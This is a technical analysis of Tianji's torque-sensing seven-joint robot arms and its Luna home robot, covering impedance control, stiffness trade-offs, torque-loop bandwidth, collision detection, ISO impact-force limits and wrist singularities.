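The target position is x_d and the actual position is x. K is the stiffness, in newtons per metre, and D is the damping, in newton-seconds per metre. The spring pulls harder the further the hand is from its target, and the damper resists differences between the hand's speed and the target's, which stops the hand from bouncing.

On each cycle, the computer reads the encoders, works out where the hand is, and calculates F from this law. It multiplies F by Jᵀ to obtain a torque for each joint, adds the torque that holds up the arm, and passes the total to the torque loops. None of these steps requires measuring the contact force. The torque sensors are there to make sure that the joints produce the calculated torques.

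The right damping D depends on the stiffness K and on m, the arm's effective mass at the hand. The hand settles fastest without overshooting when D = 2√(Km). For an effective mass of 3 kg, that is about 77 N·s/m at a stiffness of 500 N/m and about 424 N·s/m at 15,000 N/m.

DLR also uses impedance control in its walking robot TORO, which can control the torque in almost every joint. The method is old enough to be taught in courses. In the University of Notre Dame's laboratory exercise *Robot Leg Part II* (2026), students set the stiffness and damping felt at the foot of a two-jointed leg. Tianji's use of the method is therefore ordinary, and any advantage has to come from how accurately and quickly its joints carry out the control law.

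### Admittance and direct force control

Admittance control reverses Hogan's relation. The robot measures the force on its hand, often with a wrist sensor, calculates how a spring and damper would move under that force, and commands that motion. This suits arms that accept only position commands, as most factory robots do. Such an arm is precise in open space and can imitate a very stiff spring, but it is more likely to bounce against a hard surface, because a tiny position error produces a large force before the controller can react.

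An impedance-controlled arm has roughly the opposite strengths. It handles hard surfaces better because a small position error changes the requested force only a little. But when the arm isn't touching anything, any torque error pushes it off its target.

In direct force control, the engineer specifies a force, such as 20 newtons behind a screwdriver, and the robot keeps adjusting until the measured force matches. This works well for polishing and wiping, where the force matters but the exact depth does not. It needs a safeguard for lost contact, because if the tool slips off the part, the measured force falls to zero and the controller speeds up the arm to try to restore it. Engineers often use direct force control in one direction and make the arm behave like a stiff spring in the others, so a robot can press a cloth down with a steady force while following an accurate path across a table.

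### An insertion 2 millimetres off target

Suppose a robot has to put a metal pin into a hole, and the hole is 2 millimetres to the left of where the robot's software expects it. Errors like this are normal. Flexiv, a robot maker that sells force-controlled arms, lists four causes in its product brochure and treats them as impossible to eliminate: variation between parts, bending under load, errors that build up over earlier assembly steps, and systematic errors in AI vision.

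The pin enters the mouth of the hole, whose sloping rim guides it to the left. The spring pulls it back towards the target, 2 millimetres to the right. According to GENTO, the stiffness of Tianji's arms at the hand reaches 15,000 N/m. At that setting, the pin presses on the side of the hole with

15,000 × 0.002 = 30 N

which is about the weight of 3 kilograms. That is enough to jam the pin or scratch the hole, and it could break a plastic connector. At 500 N/m the force is 500 × 0.002 = 1 N, and the pin slides in with only light pressure on one side.

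Errors of this size may come from the arm as well as the part, judging by Tianji's own figures. EqualOcean reported an average trajectory error of 1.89 millimetres and a control latency as low as 5 milliseconds. Neither figure comes with test conditions. A hand moving at 0.38 metres per second covers 1.9 millimetres in 5 milliseconds, so delay alone could account for the error. A slow insertion should have a smaller error, because the hand moves less during the delay.

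### What a high maximum stiffness is good for

A stiffness of 500 N/m is much gentler on the pin, but it also lets other forces move the hand more easily. The maximum stiffness, thirty times higher, limits that movement. The table compares the two settings, using the 0.5-newton force error that follows from Tianji's claimed accuracy.

| Effect at the hand | At 500 N/m | At 15,000 N/m |
|---|---|---|
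| Shift caused by a 0.5 N force error | 1 mm | 0.03 mm |
| Sag if the software misses 100 g of the load | 2 mm | 0.07 mm |
| Distance from surface to target for a 20 N push | 40 mm | 1.3 mm |
| Energy in the spring during a 20 N push | 0.4 J | 0.013 J |

At the soft setting, the arm cannot reliably find the hole if its software has the gripper's weight slightly wrong. Drilling and riveting are harder still because the tool shakes the hand. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Scientists Develop Advanced Low-Damping Impedance Control for Collaborative Robots* (2026) lists impact riveting, spot welding and precise shaft-hole assembly among the jobs that need high stiffness.

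The last row of the table shows that a soft spring can be less gentle than a stiff one. To push with 20 newtons at 500 N/m, the robot has to place its target 40 millimetres inside the part. If the part suddenly gives way, the hand accelerates towards that target. Without damping, the 0.4 joules stored in the spring would bring 3 kilograms to about half a metre per second. With a stiff spring and a nearer target, the hand moves only 1.3 millimetres and stops.

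Stiffness can also differ by direction, because K in the impedance law is a table of numbers, not a single number. For the pin, an engineer might choose a stiff spring along the hole, to push the pin all the way in, and a soft one sideways, so that the pin can shift into line with the hole. The best values depend on the task, and engineers usually find them by trial. NIMTE's *Smarter Robots* (2026), a news item from a materials institute in Ningbo, lists adjusting stiffness among the contact skills that people now expect robots to master.

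The 15,000 N/m figure therefore measures how firmly Tianji's arm can hold its position, not how gently it can touch something. A rigid factory robot with no force control can be stiffer still. Gentleness depends more on the lowest stiffness at which the arm still works well, the force error at the tool and the mass behind the hand. GENTO's article gives no minimum stiffness. For delicate work such as assembling plastic connectors, force specifications are more useful than maximum stiffness. The seven-jointed arm in Tsinghua University's equipment listing has a controlled force range of 1 to 150 newtons. Huayan Robotics, which makes a rival seven-jointed arm, claims a force accuracy of 0.1 newtons at the hand, about the weight of two sheets of office paper.

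The hardware also limits programmed stiffness. To give the hand a stiffness of 15,000 N/m from 0.6 metres away, a single joint has to act like a spring of 15,000 × 0.6² = 5,400 N·m per radian. Harmonic gears that fit a robot's shoulder often have a stiffness of around 10,000 N·m per radian, so the software spring would be about half as stiff as the gear itself. Seven joints in a row make this harder because the bending in each adds up.

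### 160 hertz, 120 hertz and 1 kilohertz

Torque-loop bandwidth is the highest frequency at which a joint can follow changes in the requested torque. Engineers usually set this limit where the delivered torque swing falls to 71 percent of the requested swing. GENTO gives 160 hertz for Tianji's core arms and 120 hertz for the M20, which carries 20 kilograms per arm. Huayan claims at least 100 hertz.

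For a simple system, the time a joint takes to go from 10 to 90 percent of a new torque is about 0.35 divided by the bandwidth, or 2.2 milliseconds at 160 hertz, 2.9 at 120 and 3.5 at 100. The M20 is probably slower because it needs larger motors and gears, which take longer to accelerate. All three responses are much faster than a slow insertion needs. A 3-kilogram hand naturally oscillates at about 11 hertz on a 15,000 N/m spring and about 2 hertz on a 500 N/m spring, so the torque loop has plenty of time to produce the requested force.

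The comparison between companies is rough, because bandwidth depends on the test. A joint follows small swings at higher frequencies than large ones, since large swings use up the voltage available to the motor. The result also depends on whether the tester clamps the output or lets the arm move. GENTO gives neither the swing size nor the output condition for its 160 hertz figure.

The M6 arm also has a software development kit (SDK), which lets customers write their own control programs. GENTO rates the SDK for real-time control at 1 kilohertz, meaning a program can exchange data with the arm once every millisecond. This rate doesn't determine how fast the joints respond. If a program requests a torque that swings 500 times a second, the arm can receive every command, but most of the swing won't reach the hand. The high rate still helps because the program can update its request about six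 times during each cycle of a 160-hertz swing.

The kinds of command an arm accepts matter as much as how often it accepts them. Franka lets a customer read the state of its arm at 1 kilohertz and use a model of the arm's dynamics. The customer can also set the stiffness of the arm's built-in impedance controllers, using slower commands outside the real-time loop. Flexiv publishes sample code for sending joint torques in real time, so a researcher can replace the maker's control law entirely. Unitree's arm offers an intermediate option. Its motors accept a torque, an angle and a speed together with a stiffness and a damping, so the spring law can run inside each joint. GENTO's description of the M6 does not specify which kinds of command its SDK accepts. An arm that accepts only positions at 1 kilohertz would be much less useful to a laboratory that studies contact than one that also accepts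 torques.

The 5-millisecond latency probably covers the whole route from an outside command to the arm's response. It cannot be the delay inside the torque loop, because a loop with that much delay would start to shake at frequencies well below 160 hertz. One cycle at 160 hertz lasts 6.25 milliseconds, and a correction that arrives half a cycle late, or about 3.1 milliseconds, pushes in exactly the wrong direction.

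### Flexible gears and friction

The torque loop has to work through gears that bend and rub. On the motor's side of the gears,

Bθ̈ + τ + τ_f = τ_m

where τ_m is the motor's torque after the gears have multiplied it, τ_f is friction, τ is the torque that reaches the arm, and θ is the motor's angle divided by the gear ratio. B is the inertia of the motor's spinning rotor as felt through the gears, and it grows with the square of the ratio. A rotor of 0.00001 kg·m² behind a ratio of 100 acts like one of 0.1 kg·m². If the gears have a stiffness of 10,000 N·m per radian and something holds the arm still, the rotor bounces against them about 50 times a second.

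A simple torque loop adds a correction proportional to the error, τ_m = τ_d + G(τ_d − τ), where τ_d is the requested torque and G is a gain that the engineer chooses. Putting this into the equation above and dividing by 1 + G gives

Bθ̈/(1 + G) + τ + τ_f/(1 + G) = τ_d

so the loop makes both the rotor and the friction seem smaller by a factor of 1 + G. With a gain of 9, the 0.13 N·m of static friction that Kim and colleagues found in their motor would act like 0.013. The bounce would speed up from 50 to about 160 hertz, which lets the joint follow faster requests. These are round numbers and not Tianji's, but they show how a torque loop can respond faster than the bare mechanism.

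Delay limits how high the gain can be. At 160 hertz, a delay of 1 millisecond is about a sixth of a cycle. The sensor and the motor also sit on opposite sides of the flexible gears, so a change in motor torque takes a moment to show up in the reading. If the gain is too high, the loop keeps correcting errors that have already reversed, and the joint buzzes or shakes.

Friction is harder to remove than this equation implies, because it changes abruptly when a joint starts to move. A joint that sticks needs extra torque to break free. Once it slips, that torque is too much, so the joint overshoots its target and sticks again on the other side. Engineers can add a prediction of the friction to the motor's command, but adding too much makes the joint creep by itself, and the right amount varies by robot and by joint. The software manual for JAKA's collaborative arms lists a separate friction-compensation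 setting for each joint, used when a person guides the arm by hand. The defaults are 90 for the first three joints and 70 for the last three on the Zu7, but only 5 and 10 on the much smaller MiniCobo.

### Hard surfaces

First contact with a hard surface is the most difficult moment for the controller. Suppose a hand with an effective mass of 3 kilograms reaches a clamped metal part at 0.1 metres per second, and the contact has a stiffness of a million newtons per metre. The force peaks at v√(mk), or about 170 newtons, and the hand bounces off after 5.4 milliseconds. The hand moves less than 0.2 millimetres into the surface, so even a programmed spring of 15,000 N/m adds less than 3 newtons. A softer spring would therefore hardly change the peak force, but approaching at 0.01 metres per second would cut it to 17 newtons.

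If the hand stays in contact, this combination has a natural frequency of about 92 hertz. That is much closer to the torque loop's limit than the programmed spring's 11 hertz in open space, so an arm that moves smoothly in the air can chatter against steel. Errors in the model of the arm make this worse. According to the Chinese Academy of Sciences item, model errors and outside disturbances cause large force errors in conventional impedance control that can make the system unstable.

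A software spring can add energy to the hand's motion. The controller reads the hand's position once per cycle, of length T, and holds the force constant until the next reading, so the force is on average half a cycle out of date. If the spring has stiffness K and the hand moves at speed v, the force is too low by about KvT/2 as the hand moves into the spring and too high by the same amount on the way out. The spring therefore gives back more energy than it took in. If nothing absorbs the surplus, each bounce can be larger than the last.

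Ed Colgate and Gerd Schenkel worked out the limit in the 1990s for devices that let people feel virtual objects. In one dimension, and for a spring alone, the physical damping b in the mechanism has to satisfy

b > KT/2

At 15,000 N/m and a cycle of 1 millisecond, the minimum damping is 7.5 N·s/m, so friction-like losses have to resist a hand moving at 0.1 metres per second with at least 0.75 newtons. At 500 N/m, the minimum is only 0.25 N·s/m. Tianji's internal controller may run faster than its 1-kilohertz interface, which would lower both minimums. Extra delay raises them. If a customer's own computer calculated the force of the 15,000 N/m spring and it arrived 5 milliseconds late, the minimum would rise by about 75 N·s/m.

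The formula is an illustration, not a pass-or-fail test for a real arm, which has seven flexible joints instead of one rigid slider. The full version of the bound also adds the size of the programmed damping, because a software damper acts late too. However, the bound guarantees stability against every object that doesn't supply its own energy, so an arm that violates it may still be stable against the few objects it touches.

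The physical damping in b comes largely from gear friction, which the torque loop reduces. A gain of 9 leaves a tenth of it. The more a joint's friction is reduced, the less damping remains to stabilize a stiff contact, so a maker that advertises both very sensitive joints and very high stiffness needs another source of damping. Engineers often avoid this conflict by approaching slowly with a soft spring and stiffening the arm only after it has settled against the part. A rubber pad on the tool also helps because it softens the contact and absorbs energy without delay.

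## Detecting collisions and limiting force near people

GENTO had Luna hand objects to visitors in Austin, and Tianji intends the robot for homes, so its arms will touch people both on purpose and by accident. With torque sensors in the joints, a controller can detect this contact anywhere along an arm and limit how hard the arm keeps pushing, but it can do much less about the first few milliseconds of a collision.

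### Separating a touch from the arm's own motion

A joint's torque reading changes constantly as the arm moves, because lifting and accelerating the arm take torque. To detect contact, the computer uses the arm's equation of motion to predict the torque the movement needs, then subtracts it from the measured torque. If the equation is accurate, the remainder comes from an outside force.

Doing this directly requires every joint's acceleration. Encoders measure only angles, and calculating acceleration from angles greatly amplifies their noise. *Robot Collisions* (Haddadin, De Luca and Albu-Schäffer, 2017) recommends a momentum observer, which needs only angles, speeds and torques. If a joint supplies 10 N·m more than gravity requires for 10 milliseconds, the arm's angular momentum about that joint should rise by 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 kg·m²/s. If it rises by only 0.06, an external torque averaging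 0.04 / 0.01 = 4 N·m removed the other 0.04.

For a whole arm, the momentum is p = M(q)q̇, and the observer calculates

r = K [ p(t) − p(0) − ∫ (τ + Cᵀq̇ − g + r) dt ]

The integral adds up the momentum the arm should have gained from the measured torques τ, its own motion and gravity, plus the outside torque estimated so far. The residual r is the running estimate of the outside torque in each joint, and K is the observer's gain. With a perfect model, the residual follows ṙ = K(τ_ext − r), so after a sudden push it closes 63 percent of the gap to the true outside torque τ_ext in 1/K seconds.

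An observer that uses motor current instead of joint torque sensors can register gear friction as contact. In *Learning-Enhanced Observer for Sensorless Task-Null-Space Compliant Control* (2026), researchers moved a Franka arm in a circle with no contact and no force sensor, and the observer's output still changed strongly with the arm's posture.

The residual also helps locate the contact. A push on the forearm produces no torque in the wrist joints beyond it, so if joints one to four have a residual and joints five to seven have none, the contact is probably on the link after joint four. Finding the exact spot on that link is harder.

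### Setting the threshold

In practice, the residual is never exactly zero, so the controller needs a threshold. Haddadin and colleagues set one for each joint by moving the arm without contact, recording the largest residual and adding a small margin. Anything above the threshold counts as a collision. This prevents most false alarms, but the robot can miss light contacts and detect soft ones late.

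Errors in the model usually matter more than the sensor's resolution. Underestimating a load held 0.6 metres from the shoulder by 100 grams creates a false contact torque of about 0.6 N·m. The force needed to trigger an alarm depends on where a person touches the arm. If the threshold at the shoulder is 2 N·m, a push of 3.3 newtons on the robot's hand, 0.6 metres away, is enough to reach it, but a push on the upper arm, 0.1 metres from the joint, has to be 20 newtons.

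The gain K involves a similar compromise, since a higher gain shortens the detection delay but lets through more noise. With a gain of 50 per second and a threshold of 2 N·m, a sudden outside torque of 10 N·m triggers the alarm after 4.5 milliseconds, and one of 3 N·m takes 22 milliseconds. A torque of 1.5 N·m never triggers it because it is below the threshold. Haddadin and colleagues needed a gain of at least 500 per second for almost immediate detection in an ideal simulation, but could use only 25 to 75 on their real arm.

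Recent work has kept the method and tried to reduce its trade-offs. *Contact Sensing via Joint Torque Sensors and a Force/Torque Sensor* (2025) applies it to legged robots, with one threshold for the combined residual of all the joints. *Fast Contact Detection via Fusion of Joint and Inertial Sensors* (2025) adds motion sensors to parallel robots, in which several arms move one platform, to detect contact quickly with fewer false alarms. A simpler remedy is to filter out slow changes in the residual, since most model errors vary slowly and a hard knock causes a fast change. The controller then needs a second, slower check for sustained pushes.

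### What the robot does next

The simplest reaction is to stop, but a stationary arm can block a person's way or pin them against a table. The robot can instead retreat, using the sign of the residual to choose a direction, or lower its programmed stiffness so the person can push the arm aside.

How the robot should react depends on whether the person meant to touch it. A 1-kilogram bottle in a hand 0.6 metres from the shoulder adds about 6 N·m of torque at the shoulder, which decreases as a visitor takes the bottle's weight. A controller can use this decrease as a signal to open the fingers. If it treats the decrease as a collision, it may pull the bottle away, and if it mistakes a bump for a visitor's grip, it may drop the bottle. GENTO does not explain how Luna, or the person controlling it, decides when to let go.

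### The first impact

Haddadin and colleagues drove a DLR/KUKA arm into the head of a crash-test dummy at 2 metres per second. The contact lasted about 10 milliseconds, and the collision alarm came about 5 milliseconds after the force began to rise. Part of the delay came from the links and gears, which had to bend before the joint sensors registered much torque. After the alarm, the motors still had to slow the arm.

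A faster reaction reduces the impact. In *ReflexArc* (2026), a humanoid swung its arm down onto a box and withdrew it when its touch-sensitive skin detected contact. The first force peak was 21.64 newtons with an added delay and 14.25 newtons without it, a reduction of 34 percent. The impulse (force added up over time) fell by more than half. About two-thirds of the first peak remained, even though the reflex did not have to wait for torque to reach a joint.

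The rest depends on speed, mass and softness. The International Organization for Standardization, ISO, published limits for contact between people and industrial robots in 2016, in the technical specification ISO/TS 15066. As Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, explain, its model treats the robot and the body part as two masses, m_R and m_H, with a spring of stiffness k between them for the body's soft tissue. At the moment of greatest compression, both masses move at the same speed, and the spring holds the energy ½μv², where v is their relative speed before impact and 1/μ = 1/m_R + 1/m_H. A spring under force F stores F²/2k, so the peak force has the same form as against hard metal, with μ in place of the hand's mass:

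F = v√(μk)

For m_R, the specification allows half the mass of the robot's moving parts plus the whole load. Tianji's 8-kilogram arm, treated as a machine by itself, therefore counts as 4 kilograms when empty and 9 with a 5-kilogram load. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi (2023), in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066*, list a mass of 40 kilograms and a stiffness of 25,000 N/m for the chest. At 0.5 metres per second, the empty arm gives μ = 3.64 kg and

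F = 0.5 × √(3.64 × 25,000) ≈ 151 N

The load raises this to 214 newtons. The chest's limit is 140 newtons for sustained contact and 280 newtons for contact shorter than half a second, so both impacts are within the short-contact limit if the person can move away. The table also covers the hand and face, with limits from the same list. For a body part with a wall or table behind it, m_H is infinite and the sustained limit applies, as Zanella and colleagues recommend.

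| Contact at 0.5 m/s | Empty arm (N) | Arm with 5 kg (N) | Limit (N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest, free to move | 151 | 214 | 280 |
| Chest, against a wall | 158 | 237 | 140 |
| Hand, free to move | 99 | 103 | 280 |
| Hand, against a table | 274 | 411 | 140 |
| Face, free to move | 198 | 235 | 65 (sustained) |

A free hand is so light that it moves away when hit, so the robot's load hardly matters. The face is the worst case for a robot in a home, where people sit and bend down and children may be present. Even doubling the sustained force limit for the face would allow only 130 newtons. The force on the face also peaks after about 8 milliseconds, compared with 19 for an empty arm against the chest, so the robot's reflex has less time to reduce it.

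These forces are rough estimates. Zanella and colleagues cite experiments in which the half-mass rule was often too cautious but underestimated the hazard in some arm postures. The formula also leaves out the motors. In the arm that Haddadin and colleagues simulated, the links had an effective mass of 4 kilograms at the point of impact, and the spinning rotors behind the flexible gears added the equivalent of another 13. The rotors contribute little to a short, hard impact but more to a longer push.

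The limits are also uncertain. Zanella and colleagues trace them partly to a University of Mainz study that measured when pressure began to hurt at 29 places on 100 adults' bodies. Behrens and Zimmermann (2022), in *Bestimmung biomechanischer Korridore zur Bewertung von mechanischen Gefährdungen*, describe the limits as values from a literature review that nobody had checked on human subjects. The two accounts are consistent if the pressure limits came from Mainz and the force limits from the literature. The German research institute Fraunhofer IFF later tested impacts and pinching on more than 100 people, and Behrens and Zimmermann present the resulting limits as promising replacements.

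Padding reduces the peak force without detecting the collision. *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026) reports much lower peak pressures in falls and impacts when a life-size humanoid was covered with soft protectors. Driving slowly near people has a more predictable effect, because halving the speed halves the force in ISO's formula.

### Hazards that joint sensors don't remove

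A robot arm that clamps a person's hand can keep pressing on it after the first impact. If the arm's target position is 15 millimetres beyond the surface of the trapped hand, an arm with a programmed stiffness of 15,000 N/m presses with about 190 newtons, allowing for the hand's own softness. At 500 N/m the force is about 7 newtons. A torque-sensing arm can detect the trapped hand and back away, unless its controller simply stops the arm and locks the brakes.

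Joint sensors also cannot measure how sharp an object is. If a robot pushes a flat screwdriver with a 4 by 0.8 millimetre tip into someone's skin with 20 newtons, the pressure is 625 newtons per square centimetre, but the joints register the same torque as for a harmless push with a padded palm. DGUV (2019), Germany's statutory accident insurer, therefore describes the limit as a curve, in which the permitted force rises with the contact area up to a fixed maximum. In a 2016 talk reported in Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*, Roberta Nelson Shea of the robot maker Universal Robots asked whether a force-limited robot holding a knife could be acceptable. Torque readings alone are not enough to decide that, and they also don't show whether a pan is hot.

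A dropped load can carry far more energy than the moving arm. A 5-kilogram load gains 49 joules when it falls one metre, while the 4 kilograms in the impact formula carry half a joule at 0.5 metres per second. Brakes can hold the arm up after a power failure, but they don't keep the fingers closed.

The wheeled base can also hit people's legs, and the robot can tip over. Suppose an 80-kilogram robot drives into a standing person's shin at 0.5 metres per second. With ISO's constants for the lower leg and the robot's full mass, the formula gives a force of about 760 newtons, against a short-contact limit of 260. The arm joints may barely register the impact. If the same robot's wheels are 0.2 metres from its centre line, a steady sideways push of about 130 newtons at a height of 1.2 metres can tip it over. 智东西 says Luna has whole-body force control, but does not say whether that includes detecting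 a bump at the base.

### Standards and certification

In 2025, ISO moved most of the requirements of ISO/TS 15066 into ISO 10218-2:2025, its main standard for industrial robot installations. The British edition, BSI's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), places the contact limits in Annex M, which is "informative", meaning that it gives guidance rather than requirements. According to Zanella and colleagues, the methods for calculating safe contact did not change. European standards bodies have until March 2027 to withdraw conflicting national standards.

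The 2025 text also drops the term "collaborative robot". Only a complete application, including the tool, the workpiece and the task, can qualify as collaborative. A force-limited arm that passes an assessment with a rubber gripper would need another if it were fitted with a screwdriver. The standard does not cover consumer products or service robots that the public can approach, so it would not apply to Luna in a home.

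ISO 13482 is a closer fit for a home robot. It dates from 2014 and covers personal care robots, including mobile servants. In 2025, ISO was revising it and drafting another standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright, such as two-legged humanoids. Luna has four wheels and presumably stands without active balancing, so its stability is closer to a conventional mobile robot's.

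GENTO names no safety certification for Luna or its arms in its Gizmodo article, and 智东西 names none in its September report on Tianji. Either company may hold certificates not mentioned there. For use near people, a certificate would need to cover the reliability of the functions that limit speed and force, as well as the accuracy of the torque sensors. Buyers would also need impact forces measured on the complete robot, with and without a load, and a stability test with its arms extended.

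## The arms and the robots built from them

Tianji builds its torque-sensing joints into seven-joint arms, which it sells to other robot makers and uses in its own robots. In its Gizmodo article, GENTO lists three models, the M6-Lite, M6 and M20, for work ranging from data collection to heavy industrial handling, but it calls Luna's arms "M6S Lite". 智东西 also uses the name M6S Lite, and calls the heavy arm the M20S. The five names probably refer to three arms, because GENTO uses both names for the light arm in one article, and the M20 and M20S both carry 20 kilograms.

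The M6S Lite, which Tianji released in 2026, weighs 8 kilograms and can carry 5 kilograms. It suits data collection, where a person may steer the arm for hours but the loads are light. The M6 is the established model and is used on Marvin Pro, but GENTO doesn't give its payload or mass. The M20S is for heavy loads, and as of September, Tianji had only recently begun delivering it. According to 智东西, it is the world's first force-controlled humanoid arm that can carry 20 kilograms.

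### Payload and mass

The M6S Lite's payload is 62.5 percent of its own mass, which 智东西 calls the highest ratio in the industry. The ratio matters because an arm's motors have to lift the arm as well as the load. With a full load 0.6 metres from the shoulder, the M6S Lite needs about 53 N·m of torque at the shoulder, 24 N·m of which holds up the arm.

Other makers' figures support part of the claim. The University of Waterloo's *User-Friendly Lightweight Arm* describes the Kinova Gen3, which also has a torque sensor in each of its seven joints. Fairino sells a seven-jointed arm for humanoids. The table adds two arms from UFACTORY's *Lite 6* product page, which compares several models. It also includes a heavy factory arm from Techman Robot's *TM20S*.

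| Arm | Joints | Payload (kg) | Mass (kg) | Payload/mass | Reach (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tianji M6S Lite | 7 | 5 | 8 | 62.5% | not given |
| Kinova Gen3 | 7 | 4 | 8.2 | 49% | 0.90 |
| Fairino humanoid arm | 7 | 3 | about 8 | 38% | 0.60 |
| UFACTORY xArm 7 | 7 | 3.5 | 14.3 | 24% | 0.70 |
| UFACTORY xArm 6 | 6 | 5 | 12.5 | 40% | 0.70 |
| Techman TM20S | 6 | 20 | 33.3 | 60% | 1.30 |

Tianji's arm has the best ratio here, but the ratio doesn't account for reach. The load on the shoulder depends on the payload multiplied by its distance from the shoulder, so the M6S Lite carrying 5 kilograms would need a reach of 0.72 metres to strain its shoulder as much as the Kinova does carrying 4 kilograms. The TM20S nearly matches Tianji's ratio with an arm 1.3 metres long.

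The claim is also wrong if it covers research arms. About two decades ago, DLR designed its third lightweight arm to lift roughly its own mass of 14 kilograms, though KUKA rated its commercial version for only 7. A payload rating depends partly on how much wear and heat the maker will accept, which varies between makers. The rating normally includes the hand, so a 1-kilogram hand would leave the M6S Lite with 4 kilograms for the object.

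A heavier payload requires a heavier arm and more torque at the shoulder. If the M20 had the same payload-to-weight ratio as the M6S Lite, it would weigh 32 kilograms, about as much as the TM20S. Holding a full load 0.6 metres out would then take about 212 N·m at the shoulder, four times as much as the M6S Lite needs. Two such arms would put 64 kilograms on the robot's base before it picked anything up. The joints also respond more slowly, with a torque-loop bandwidth of 120 hertz instead of 160.

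The extra mass also makes a collision worse. ISO's contact formula uses half the moving mass plus the load, which is 36 kilograms for a loaded 32-kilogram arm. At 0.5 metres per second, it would hit a person's chest with about 344 newtons, above the short-contact limit of 280. The loaded M6S Lite stays below that limit at the same speed, which is a good reason to use the lighter arm in a home robot.

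### What the seventh joint adds

An arm with six joints can usually hold its hand at a given position and angle in only a few separate postures. A seventh joint connects those postures, so the elbow can swing while the hand stays still.

If the upper arm and forearm are each 0.3 metres long and the wrist is 0.5 metres from the shoulder, the elbow can be anywhere on a circle with a radius of √(0.3² − 0.25²) ≈ 0.17 metres, except where a joint reaches its limit.

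This freedom helps when a robot copies a person's movements. *RynnWorld-Teleop* (2026) controlled two Tianji arms with motion trackers on the operator's chest, wrists and upper arms. The wrist trackers show where the robot's hands should go, and the upper-arm trackers presumably show where its elbows should be. A six-jointed arm could match both only by luck.

UFACTORY's two arms both reach 0.7 metres, but the one with an extra, seventh joint is 1.8 kilograms heavier and carries 1.5 kilograms less. Every joint between the added one and the shoulder has to carry its weight. Tianji's high payload ratio is more impressive because its arm also has the extra joint.

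### Singularities

A singularity is a posture in which an arm cannot move its hand in some direction, however fast its joints turn. The simplest example is a straight elbow. A person with a fully stretched arm can swing their hand up, down or sideways, but at that instant turning the elbow doesn't move the hand toward or away from the shoulder.

The equation ẋ = Jq̇ converts joint speeds, q̇, into hand speed, ẋ. At a singularity, the Jacobian J has no inverse. For an arm that moves in a plane and has two links of length L, the determinant of J is L² sin θ, where θ is the angle by which the elbow is bent. The determinant is zero when the elbow is straight, so that position is a singularity.

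Postures near a singularity cause trouble too. The hand of this arm is 2L cos(q/2) from the shoulder, so moving it directly towards the shoulder at speed v requires an elbow speed of

q̇ = v / (L sin(q/2))

If an arm's links are 0.3 metres long and its hand moves at 0.1 metres per second, an elbow bent by 90 degrees has to turn at 27 degrees per second. At a bend of 10 degrees, it has to turn at 219 degrees per second, and at 1 degree, about 2,190. Fairino rates the last five joints of its humanoid arm for at least 180 degrees per second, so an ordinary hand movement can require a nearly straight arm to bend faster than its joints can turn. The arm then lags behind, leaves its path or stops.

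Singularities also explain why joint torque sensors barely register a push along the line of a nearly straight arm.

### The cross-axis wrist

GENTO says the arms have a human-like wrist with crossed axes that "eliminates singularities" and makes teleoperation feel more natural. No wrist can remove the singularity that occurs when the elbow is straight, so the claim can only apply to the wrist, and even there it is too strong.

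The mathematician Daniel Gottlieb proved in the 1980s that a wrist made of freely rotating joints always has singularities, no matter how many joints it has. The argument is easiest with three joints. Without singularities, the joints could copy any gradual change in the hand's orientation. Turning one joint through two full turns takes the hand through the same full rotation twice. One can gradually shrink this double rotation to no movement at all, while the hand still starts and finishes every version in the same orientation. The joints would have to copy each version, ending with a joint that never turns. But the number of full turns a joint makes cannot go gradually from two to zero, so at some point the joints must fail to copy the hand, and that point is a singularity.

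A designer can still choose where the singularities are. In the common industrial layout, which SEW-Eurodrive's *ARTICULATED_RRRRRR_M10* sets out for the company's robot-control software, the last three axes meet at one point. Usually the first rolls the forearm, the second bends the wrist and the third rolls the tool. When the wrist is straight, the two rolling axes line up and turn the hand the same way, so the hand loses one direction of rotation. This is a bad place for a singularity because a straight wrist is in the middle of the working range.

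GENTO does not give the geometry of its wrist. The name suggests a forearm roll followed by two bending axes at right angles to each other, which is roughly how a human wrist moves. In that layout, the first and third axes line up only when the middle joint is bent by 90 degrees. The table shows how fast a joint may have to turn, as a multiple of the hand's turning speed, when only the three wrist joints move.

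| Bend of the middle joint | Roll–bend–roll wrist | Wrist with crossed bending axes |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | no limit | 1.0 |
| 5° | 11.5 | 1.0 |
| 30° | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 60° | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| 80° | 1.0 | 5.8 |
| 90° | 1.0 | no limit |

If Tianji stops the middle joint at 60 degrees, for example, the wrist never reaches a singularity, and its joints never have to turn more than twice as fast as the hand. This does not contradict Gottlieb's proof, which applies only to joints that can turn all the way round. However, the wrist by itself then cannot reach some orientations.

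The seventh joint also helps, because in most postures swinging the elbow supplies the rotation that a singular wrist has lost. Or the controller can swing the elbow earlier to change the bend in the wrist and avoid the singularity.

GENTO's wrist may therefore be free of singularities everywhere the arm normally works. That would help an operator, because people often hold their wrists straight, and a robot with the usual industrial wrist can jerk when it copies them. Stanford's *Novel intrinsically safe light-weight dexterous torque controlled robotic manipulator*, a description of an invention, also claims a "singularity free wrist". A drawing of the wrist with its joint limits would let a buyer check GENTO's claim.

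### Luna and Skye

Luna stands 1.7 metres tall and folds to 0.79 metres. 智东西 reports that it fits into standard lifts and through narrow doors, but width matters more than height for getting through a door, and 智东西 does not give Luna's width. Folding probably helps more with stability. In the earlier tipping example, a push of 130 newtons at a height of 1.2 metres could tip the 80-kilogram robot. At 0.6 metres, it would take twice that force.

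Each of the base's four wheels has its own drive and steering, so Luna can move sideways along a kitchen counter or turn on the spot.

智东西 gives Luna 26 degrees of freedom, 14 of them in the arms. If each wheel counts once for driving and once for steering, the wheels account for another 8, and 4 remain for the body and head. Other makers do count wheels. Rainbow Robotics' *Technical Specifications* divides the 24 degrees of freedom of the wheeled RB-Y1 into 2 for the wheels, 6 for the torso, 14 for the arms and 2 for the head. *RynnWorld-Teleop* includes the hands in its total of 54 for a pair of Tianji arms with a 20-DoF hand on each. Luna's total is too low to include hands like these. Unless makers break these totals down, they are of little use for judging which robot is more capable.

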